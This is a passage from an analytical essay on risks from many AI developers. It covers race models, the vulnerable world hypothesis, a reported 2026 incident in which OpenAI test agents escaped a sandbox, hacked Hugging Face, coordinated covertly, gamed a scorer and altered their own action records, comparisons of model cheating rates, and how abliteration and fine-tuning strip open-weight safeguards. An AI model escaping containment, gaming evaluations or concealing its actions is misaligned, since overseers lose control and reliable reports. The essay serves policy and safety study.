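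A newer model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), covers a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research and laboratories choose how much computing power to use to make their models more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all, but each counts only its own share of the loss when it decides how fast to go. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact figures. Gan also assumes that adding a laboratory does not itself add danger. If each new laboratory does bring its own danger, the others may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

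A rule holding all three laboratories to the single pace that maximises their joint payoff would reduce the risk in this scenario from 75% to 6%. One laboratory slowing down by itself would reduce the risk much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that the common rule would set. Real releases come late and leave out private research, so they would not have the full effect. The model also counts only the danger that a laboratory's own AI escapes control, not the danger that others might misuse what the laboratories publish. Openness could therefore make the leading developers more careful while giving dangerous abilities to people who are not careful.

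Rivals can also restrain each other without a rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the leading model gets too far ahead of that research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, the leader does better by pausing until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible.

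In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint becomes harder if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose a level of safety only once, so a team can exploit what it knows about a rival but can't respond to the rival's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can respond to each other, but thousands of developers who don't know each other could hardly watch one another in the same way.

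### People who would choose destruction

These models assume that everyone would rather avoid a disaster, but Bostrom's **vulnerable world hypothesis** does not. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one.

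The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no institution can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

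Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He expects that hundreds of people would each destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". They may be extremely rare. If one capable person in a million would make that choice, a group of a thousand capable people has a 0.1% chance of including at least one, and a group of a million has a 63% chance.

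Some people probably want to cause mass destruction. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. It is much less clear how many such people have the ability. If they are usually bad at organising mass destruction, the risk is lower than the arithmetic suggests, but AI that supplied the missing skill would remove some of that protection.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis doesn't show that open-weight AI is a black ball. But if some AI ability were one, the remedies for the unilateralist's curse would fail against people who want destruction, because those people haven't misjudged anything. Others would have to keep the ability away from them, catch them in time or limit the damage. Bostrom thinks complete protection against inventions of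 this kind would need constant surveillance of the whole world, which is itself frightening.

### Can one careful developer protect the rest?

More developers also make it more likely that at least one is very good. If each project has a 40% chance of being run responsibly, a single project will probably be run badly, but five independent projects have a 92% chance of including at least one that is run well. This matters for proposals to merge Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but the outcome would then depend on one organisation. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that it is very unclear whether merging would be better overall, but tentatively advises against it because it would concentrate power.

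One responsible developer could help by finding a reliable way to align AI and sharing it, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI systems seek power. It could also show that a careful company can still make money, which would leave its rivals with less of an excuse for carelessness.

How much one developer's care helps depends on how others respond. Companies are reluctant to give away valuable discoveries, and experts may disagree about what the evidence shows. If a safety method slows development, careful companies may adopt it and fall behind while careless ones ignore it. A method that also makes AI more useful to customers is much more likely to spread.

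The law can help a standard spread. Varian shows that in weakest-link cases, courts have to set a level of due care and make those who fall below it pay when the system fails, because it is not generally enough to make people pay for the damage they cause.

Some protections work without the cooperation of careless developers. A company that finds and repairs a flaw in widely used software also protects people who have never thought about security. In Varian's model of attack and defence, the defender can deter the attacker if effort costs the defender less than it costs the attacker, relative to what each has at stake. Otherwise the defender has to work as hard as possible and the attacker keeps attacking.

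Someone still has to pay for the defence, and Hirshleifer found that people underprovide best-shot protection, where the single best effort determines how safe everyone is, even more than ordinary public goods. Deflecting an asteroid is an exception, because one country would gain enough to cover the whole cost. A company that receives only a small part of the benefit has much less reason to protect everyone else.

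A single careful developer can make the difference if others want to copy its methods, or if its protection works without their help and arrives in time. But one failure by a careless developer can undo everyone else's work if it causes enormous harm that nobody can contain. This may become more likely as AI improves. Good methods have time to spread while people can still repair the damage from badly run systems. If AI could design a weapon that had no defence, those methods would not help much even if nearly all developers had adopted them.

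## Will developers hold back dangerous systems?

Having many developers would be less worrying if each had good reasons to withhold a dangerous system. Several well-known writers think developers do have such reasons, though they disagree about whether the main one is engineering habit, self-preservation or money.

### Engineers test, and businesses want control

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), argues that stories about runaway AI are self-refuting because they require people clever enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything "without testing how it works". His advice about a malevolent computer that nobody could switch off is "Don't build one." He says real engineers develop a technology in small steps, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it. His evidence is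 the safety record of rich countries, where governments and engineers studied accident statistics and changed rules and designs. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents fell by more than 95% from their highs in the early twentieth century.

*Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow* replies that somebody might build such a machine unintentionally. Pinker's own evidence also shows that societies learned from accidents after many people had died. This record is a good reason to expect improvement where each accident is small enough to learn from, but a weaker reason to expect the first serious failure to be harmless.

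Yann LeCun made a similar argument when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it", and that AI would in any case run in a data centre with an off switch. In an online exchange reproduced in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, he said the worst outcome would be failing to find a way to make advanced systems safe, in which case "we won't deploy them".

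LeCun's favourite comparison is with jet aircraft. In Time's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that nobody in 1960 would have sent a thousand people across the Atlantic in an untested airliner, and that making airliners very safe took decades of careful engineering. Time's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died along the way. LeCun also expects mistakes with AI to hurt some people, as mistakes with cars and aeroplanes did, but not to wipe out humanity, according to remarks quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*.

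A commenter on the online exchange distinguished the claim that there is no threat from the claim that developers will see the threat and stop, which are easy to confuse. The second claim is a prediction about how much warning developers will get and how reliably a company like Meta would act on it. Anyone who makes that prediction should want good measurements of danger and institutions able to slow development.

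LeCun's later views give some reason to doubt the prediction. At an event reported by Brown University (2026), he said that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous", and that AI needs its own model of the world to act safely. If that criticism applies to today's agents, companies are already selling a design he thinks may be unsafe. If it doesn't, even a leading expert can misjudge which designs are dangerous, and the plan to hold back dangerous systems depends on judging this correctly.

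The third argument is commercial. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan say poor control is bad business, because a company gains little from a system that makes expensive mistakes or does things nobody asked for. They think a company can control a system without perfect alignment by auditing it, monitoring it, installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a threshold, and limiting its access to what its task needs ("least privilege").

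According to the Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, markets reward safety where people can trace the harm and know who is liable, as in aviation, but not where they can't, as in social media. In the essay itself, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a product in which a human approves every action may lose out to a less safe competitor. So whether the commercial argument works depends on who the developer is.

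### Developers with nothing to lose

The commercial argument relies on the incentives of developers such as a company that sells AI to hospitals, which has a reputation to protect, customers who can leave and enough money to be worth suing. LeCun's prediction also depends on developers who would suffer from a disaster, or at least care about one. Pinker's safety culture works only if regulators and engineers find out about accidents and can change the design.

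Someone who fine-tunes an open model and uploads it under a false name has no reputation to lose. If a criminal uses that version to break into a hospital's network, the hospital may never learn which model the criminal used, let alone who modified it. A hobbyist who publishes under a real name is easier to find, but has no customers to lose and could not pay for the damage. Most hobbyists surely don't want to hurt anyone, but good intentions are the only thing holding them back, and they may not know enough to recognise a danger.

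The need to please customers doesn't stop a developer from releasing a system that harms other people. Suppose a company sells an agent that finds sales leads by guessing its way into private mailing lists. Its customers get more leads, while the people on the lists have no contract with the company and don't know where the messages come from. The company makes money because the system is well controlled from its customers' point of view.

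People who want to do harm may be drawn to a system because it is dangerous. An early example is ChaosGPT, a 2023 agent whose anonymous creator told it to destroy humanity. It combined Auto-GPT, a free agent harness, with a model hosted by OpenAI, and it got no further than looking up nuclear weapons and posting threats on Twitter. It failed because the model was too weak to do more, not because its creator held back, and OpenAI could have cut off its access. Someone who tried this now with an open-weight model would have a far more capable agent, and no provider could cut it off.

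Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they point out that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. To deal with misuse, they rely on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by repairing software flaws faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Their commercial argument is therefore about accidents at ordinary businesses, and they don't intend it to show that everyone who can build a dangerous system will hold it back.

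### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI has a well-known name, hundreds of millions of users and a lot to lose in court, so if those incentives are enough to make a developer careful, they should have made OpenAI careful.

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find flaws in software and use them to break in. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had switched off some safeguards because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to attack. They relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep the models off the open internet.

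The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained login credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also attacked OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Some of these were credentials for the tool OpenAI used to watch for attacks.

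Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents did from 7 to 13 July, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes their findings. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on a message board they had improvised from a file-sharing system, and 700 of them joined the attack.

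METR and Redwood found that when the agents broke in, they could already produce an answer to any task without solving it properly. They broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept those answers as honest, rather than to steal the test answers, as early accounts reported. Some agents also altered the records of their own actions. Almost all the agents' discussion concerned roughly the hardest fifth of the tasks, a few of which may have been impossible.

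OpenAI had several chances to stop them:

- **26 May.** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July.** After an internal server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand how much the agents were communicating.

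The next day, agents were on the internet again. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and on 17 July OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not discover that the attackers were probably its own agents until 20 July, after a new alarm about its systems. It told the public on 21 July and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July.

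The attacking models had been running with their safeguards off. When Hugging Face's responders asked hosted models for help, the safeguards on those models made them refuse, presumably because studying an attack looks much like planning one. The responders instead used GLM-5.2, whose weights they could run themselves. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that frustration over this led to an alliance of more than 40 organisations, launched by Nvidia, to develop open security tools.

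### Does the incident refute the arguments?

Pinker was right that engineers would test the machine. But OpenAI's test caused the harm, because OpenAI had to let the models attack something to find out how dangerous they were. Testing a system before implementing it is reassuring only if the test is safe, and safe tests get harder to arrange as models get better at escaping.

LeCun's off switch also existed, and it worked once OpenAI used it, but for more than a week nobody knew it was needed. His broader prediction held up better, since the damage was limited and OpenAI changed its methods afterwards, much as an airline would after a crash. But aviation learns from crashes partly because airlines can't keep them secret. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, pointed out in Fortune that the public knew about this incident only because both companies chose to disclose it. No policy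 then in force for advanced models would have required them to tell even the government.

The incident fits Kapoor and Narayanan's account of control well. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one login, which breaks the rule of least privilege. An alarm went off, but there was no circuit breaker to stop what was happening. OpenAI says that the monitoring on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, so the company knew how to control its agents better and did so where it had customers. The commercial argument predicts less care in internal research like this, where OpenAI had no customers to lose and most of the harm fell on another company.

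Axios reports that in the weeks after the OpenAI incident, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. Toner writes that people in the industry had long expected something like this and that the best engineers still don't know how to prevent it. OpenAI's training may have contributed to its incident by sometimes rewarding agents for getting around an obstacle. One agent broke into a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received full credit.

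This is evidence that the leading developers are less careful than the arguments assume, even with few rivals and full control of their models. It doesn't show that they are as careless as everyone else. OpenAI had alarms, even if staff misjudged them, and records detailed enough for outsiders to reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done. If an individual had run the same agents on a rented server, Hugging Face might never have found out who was responsible.

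### How much models differ

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan made a rough comparison of AI agents with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which put them through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, cheated most often.

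All five models come from large companies with reputations and customers, yet the highest cheating rate is nearly eighty times the lowest. Google's two models differ by a factor of eight, so even a single company can't be described simply as careful. A model that cheats on a test isn't necessarily dangerous, and a cheap model that cheats on small tasks may do little damage. But the comparison shows that similar incentives don't lead companies to a similar standard.

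The differences probably stem more from training than from the models' capabilities. CyberScoop reported in July 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute found no relationship between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that its researchers blamed training methods. When users challenged the models about breaking rules, the models' responses described the behavior as wrong less than half the time.

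Developers who try to prevent cheating should be able to reduce it with better training. But people who fine-tune a well-behaved model without checking for cheating may unknowingly teach it to cheat if their training rewards high scores and cheating raises the score.

### When developers did hold back

A later decision by OpenAI gave the argument some support. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that it had shelved the model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison.

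Here OpenAI did what LeCun said developers would do. It saw a problem, declined to deploy the model and lost some time to its competitors. The timing suggests that incentives helped, although OpenAI might have shelved the model anyway. The Hugging Face incident had been front-page news for two months, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had told it to preserve documents. The commercial argument is meant to work this way when people can trace the harm to a specific company.

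Z.ai showed less restraint. After GLM-5.3's hacking ability jumped unexpectedly, the company delayed releasing the weights by about two weeks. That is enough time to warn some software companies and fix a few urgent flaws, but hospitals and small businesses often take months to install updates.

OpenAI could still retrain, retest or abandon its model, but Z.ai gave up those options when it published the weights. A delay is most useful when the developer might still decide against release, and there is no sign that Z.ai seriously considered withholding its model.

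### How small steps add up

Even a developer who takes danger seriously can justify releasing a series of models one by one that it would have refused to release all at once. The usual way to judge an open model is by its **marginal risk**, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. This measure makes sense for a single release. If a criminal can already download three equally good hacking models, withholding a fourth protects almost nobody.

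Developers judge each new model against existing tools, including earlier models, so small increases in risk can add up. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success using only a search engine, and developers accept a model if it raises this chance by less than one percentage point. A new model raises it to 1.5%, so its developer releases it. The next raises it to 2%, another half-point increase. After twelve such releases, the chance is 7%. No developer has broken the rule, but a single model that raised the chance from 1% to 7% would have far exceeded the limit.

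A careless developer can speed this up for everyone. If one company ignores the rule and publishes a model that raises the chance by three points at once, its careful rivals can then publish equally dangerous models and truthfully say they have added nothing to it. As in weakest-link problems of public safety, the least cautious developer sets the baseline for the rest.

Developers do consider what others have already released when deciding how cautious to be. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, compared it with existing open models, and concluded that the release would add little to what was already available. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework also let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change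 publicly and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

One way to keep the accepted level of risk from rising with each release is to compare every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2025. Once the total added risk reaches the limit, the next developer has to hold back its model while its rivals' equally dangerous models stay in circulation. Few companies would accept this unless their rivals were bound by the same limit.

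The other way is to reduce the risk between releases. In the example, if better defences took half a percentage point off the attacker's chances after each release, the chance would never rise above 1.5%. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend roughly this, arguing that limits on release can gain only a few months, which governments should use to strengthen defences. The danger of the ratchet therefore depends on whether defences improve as fast as models do. Defences against software flaws might, but for a pathogen with no vaccine or treatment, each small increase in risk could be permanent.

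### Do the few pretrainers still decide?

A defender of developer restraint can accept most of this and reply that hobbyists and anonymous fine-tuners don't matter much, because they can only build on models that others have pretrained. Nearly all the organisations that pretrain leading models are publicly known and have offices and investors. If they kept a dangerous model to themselves, nobody outside could remove its safeguards or run it in an unsafe harness.

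This reply is right about where the important decision lies, but it works only if all of these organisations decide the same way. The unilateralist's curse makes that unlikely. If twelve developers judge independently, with the same error rate as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one publishes a harmful model by mistake is about 87%. This figure overstates the real risk, because developers read the same research and tend to make the same mistakes, and because several of them never publish the weights of their best models, for commercial reasons.

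Pretrainers also have to judge what others could build from their model. Because others can add post-training, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.3, a base model that is safe to publish in June may be the basis of a dangerous one by August. Its developer can't prevent that by being more careful after publishing it.

A government can talk to, inspect or fine two dozen organisations, but not a million people who have downloaded a file. Restraint is plausible for well-known companies that keep their models closed and have recently had a safety scare. For open models, it depends on the single decision to publish. A company making that decision should consider both what the model can do on the day of release and what a skilled stranger could turn it into a year later.

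## Do trained-in safeguards survive once the weights are public?

One safety argument is that **the model will refuse**. Companies usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it. If that training lasted, it would matter much less who had the weights, because a terrorist who downloaded the model would get the same refusal as anyone else.

A more ambitious argument is that only one laboratory needs to solve the whole alignment problem, because everyone else can copy the solution.

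Refusals are imperfect even when a careful developer keeps its model closed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that skilled attackers with ten tries got past models' safeguards about half the time. But a company running a closed model can notice which tricks work and train the model against them. Someone with the weights can skip the tricks and change the model itself.

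### What refusal training changes

During pretraining, a model learns about poisons, locks and viruses from the same text it learns grammar from. Refusal training comes later and mostly changes whether the model shares what it knows. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), call this kind of change a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Further training can remove the wrapper quickly because the model already has the knowledge.

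In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal workings could determine whether it refused, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. This led to a method called **abliteration**, which removes refusals by editing the weights, without further training.

Removing safeguards has been cheap for years. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, as Toh and Jain (2026) recount in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Closed models were also vulnerable if customers could fine-tune them. Researchers led by Xiangyu Qi weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, with ten examples and less than $0.20.

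Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, takes the second case as evidence that the real weakness is fine-tuning, which restricting weights doesn't address. Toh and Jain reply that a provider can detect an attack made through its own service and withdraw the altered model. Their argument is stronger. Researchers have found harmful training examples that pass a provider's screening, but the provider can still shut the model down once it discovers the attack.

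### The safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* measures a model's "safety gap", which is the difference in dangerous ability between the model as released and the same model with its safeguards removed.

The toolkit estimates a model's dangerous ability by multiplying the share of harmful requests about biology, chemistry and hacking that the model agrees to answer by the share of harmless multiple-choice questions on related science and technology that it gets right. This is safer than measuring the ability directly, which would require a set of dangerous questions with expert answers that nobody should publish.

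The researchers compared five sizes of Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples and, in all but the largest Llama, by abliteration. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful biology requests, while the stripped models complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed the models' scores on the harmless questions.

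Those scores rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to 85% for the largest. Suppose both models comply with 5% of harmful requests before their safeguards are stripped and 95% afterwards. The small model's dangerous ability then rises from 0.03 to 0.52, and the large model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The two look almost equally harmless with their safeguards on, so a developer who tests only those versions could badly underestimate how dangerous the larger model would be without them.

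The exact numbers are less informative than the pattern. A model that knew nothing but always complied would score 0.25, because guessing gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right. A model that can pass a biology quiz may also be of little help to someone trying to make a weapon. But the gap widened with model size in both families, as one would expect if refusal training leaves knowledge intact and larger models have more of it.

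### What happens to newer models

Later tests have found the same weakness in many more models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, using up to 40 settings for each combination. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how willing, specific and convincing the answers were. It excluded any attack that reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth, since an attacker gains little from a model that agrees to harmful requests but lacks the knowledge to help. Without that rule, one Qwen model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

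Even with the rule, at least one attack brought every model above 0.74. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter.

People have also removed the safeguards from the strongest models of 2026. Stokel-Walker found altered versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 on Hugging Face, which in July hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. When Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in their test. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which describes that work, also reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

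Developers don't seem to be reliably getting better at preventing this. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent models from four families, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, with their predecessors and found that abliteration was "not uniformly" getting harder.

Removing a model's refusals can have side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested models stripped of their refusals on a betting task that the original models never refused, so any change in their decisions was accidental. The stripped Gemma model bet on a rise 12 percentage points more often than the original, and the stripped Qwen model 7 points more often. Both also used fewer words expressing uncertainty. These changes might matter a great deal to someone who lets such a model manage their money, but they would not make it much less useful to a criminal who wants working code.

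Most people who want a stripped model don't need to know how to make one. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this was different from distributing such models to everybody. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals, said it just "turns a model into an answering machine". Many users surely have harmless reasons for wanting one, and section 4 described security staff who couldn't get help from hosted models during a real attack. Still, the effort needed to strip a model is a poor guide to how many people can use the result, because only one person has to do the work.

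### Can developers make safeguards harder to remove?

**Unlearning** methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. But Bengio and colleagues report that people can reverse these methods by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples, which suggests that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed.

Another idea is **tamper-resistant training**. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training and adjusts the model so that the attack works less well. Some versions aim to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's other abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

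Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. One defence, TAR, did slightly better than the rest. It lowered the average harm score after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model but had no effect on the other two. A version of Llama that TAR's inventors published was somewhat harder to make harmful, but it scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the ordinary version, a drop few companies would accept in a model they publish.

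Tests by a defence's own inventors are a poor guide to whether it will survive once the weights are public. Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning (each step is one small adjustment of the weights), but that the best of these defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

Developers of safeguards may also defend against the wrong attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that many defences assume an attacker must teach the model something harmful. Often the model already contains the harmful information, so the attacker only has to get it to answer. Simple, well-known methods raised the attack success rate against defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Kuo and colleagues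 propose also training models to resist abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse. This may help until someone finds another attack.

Casper and colleagues think that people with enough data and computing can undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make this too much trouble. Such a defence would still be useful, because publishing the weights would help an attacker very little if removing a model's safeguards took as much data and computing as training a similar model from scratch. Safeguards built with present methods take far less than that to remove.

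### Leaving the dangerous text out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the data before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to train the model on the subject, because getting past its refusals isn't enough.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. They used harmless questions and papers as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The simplest filter dropped any document containing at least two words from a list of terms such as "pathogen", which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those that seemed harmless. Filtering used less than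 1% of the computation needed for training.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard set of multiple-choice questions, so to measure what the models really knew, the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a test in which the model judged each answer separately, without comparing it with the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

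The filtered models were also much harder to tamper with. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text filtered out of their training data, and the models still showed substantial resistance. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly defeated **circuit breaking**, another method, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

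Ten thousand steps is still not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which many people could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training text would be the greater obstacle. The harmless collection they used cost its makers over $200,000, including related datasets and tests, and a dangerous one might be much harder to assemble. But once somebody had assembled one and uploaded the retrained model, others could use that model without repeating the work.

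Filtering also did little when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

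This is a serious weakness for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could also find whatever a search tool can find, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the person needs help understanding a technical paper they have found or combining the results of twenty papers.

Filtering training data might work better if it removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filter could remove a sentence about heart surgery from a politician's biography and keep the rest. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.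 When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but GLM-5.3 is about 400 times larger than the largest model they trained. Larger models may also learn more from the few dangerous passages a filter misses. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether such models would need more thorough filtering.

Filtering pretraining data fits a world of many developers better than the other safeguards do, because only one or two dozen organisations can pretrain frontier models. A hobbyist who downloads a filtered model gets one that lacks the dangerous knowledge, without having to be careful. But every organisation that publishes comparable weights would have to filter its training data, since an attacker can choose the model with the most dangerous knowledge. Filtering also does nothing about the unfiltered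 models that people have already downloaded.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. For example, a model is unlikely to work out the unpublished details of a particular virus from cookbooks and newspapers. But it can learn to be rude or willing to help with crimes from almost any kind of text, and filtering out offensive text has not reliably prevented either.

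Filtering training data has had mixed results, even for scientific knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole field works better than filtering out a few specialised topics. They also cite OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) as a case where filtering gpt-oss's training data was ineffective, though companies publish too little about their filters for outsiders to tell why.

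Hacking ability is especially difficult to remove because so much of it is ordinary programming. If a shop's website crashes when a customer types a very long name, a programmer has to find out which line of code fails and what the computer does next. An attacker needs the same information to try to make the computer do something else. A developer could delete every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a model that is good at hacking, unless it also made the model bad at programming. Few companies would do that, because coding is one of the main things their customers pay for.

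A model can also learn to hack by practising, without reading about it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai let *GLM-5.3* practise finding security flaws in controlled environments. The model's hacking ability therefore did not come from coding alone, although Z.ai subtitled its announcement "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". Filtering the pretraining text can't prevent such practice, which comes after pretraining. Practice works well for hacking because a computer can check at once whether an attack succeeded, whereas checking an idea about a virus usually takes an experiment.

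Filtering is therefore most promising against biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic, and much less promising against computer attacks, where open models are already capable.

### What if one laboratory solves alignment?

Suppose a laboratory discovers and publishes a method that makes AI systems do what people intend. Other developers would have to adopt it, it would have to keep working as they changed their models, and nobody could be allowed to train its effects away.

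**Adoption** is the easiest of these to imagine. Bengio and colleagues report that developers of open and closed models often use each other's techniques. But developers would be unlikely to copy one that reduced a model's ability as much as TAR does. Some also publish little evidence that they test for danger. In 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no reported safety evaluations for DeepSeek's R1, and no sign that Meta or Alibaba had tested their models against attempts to remove their safeguards.

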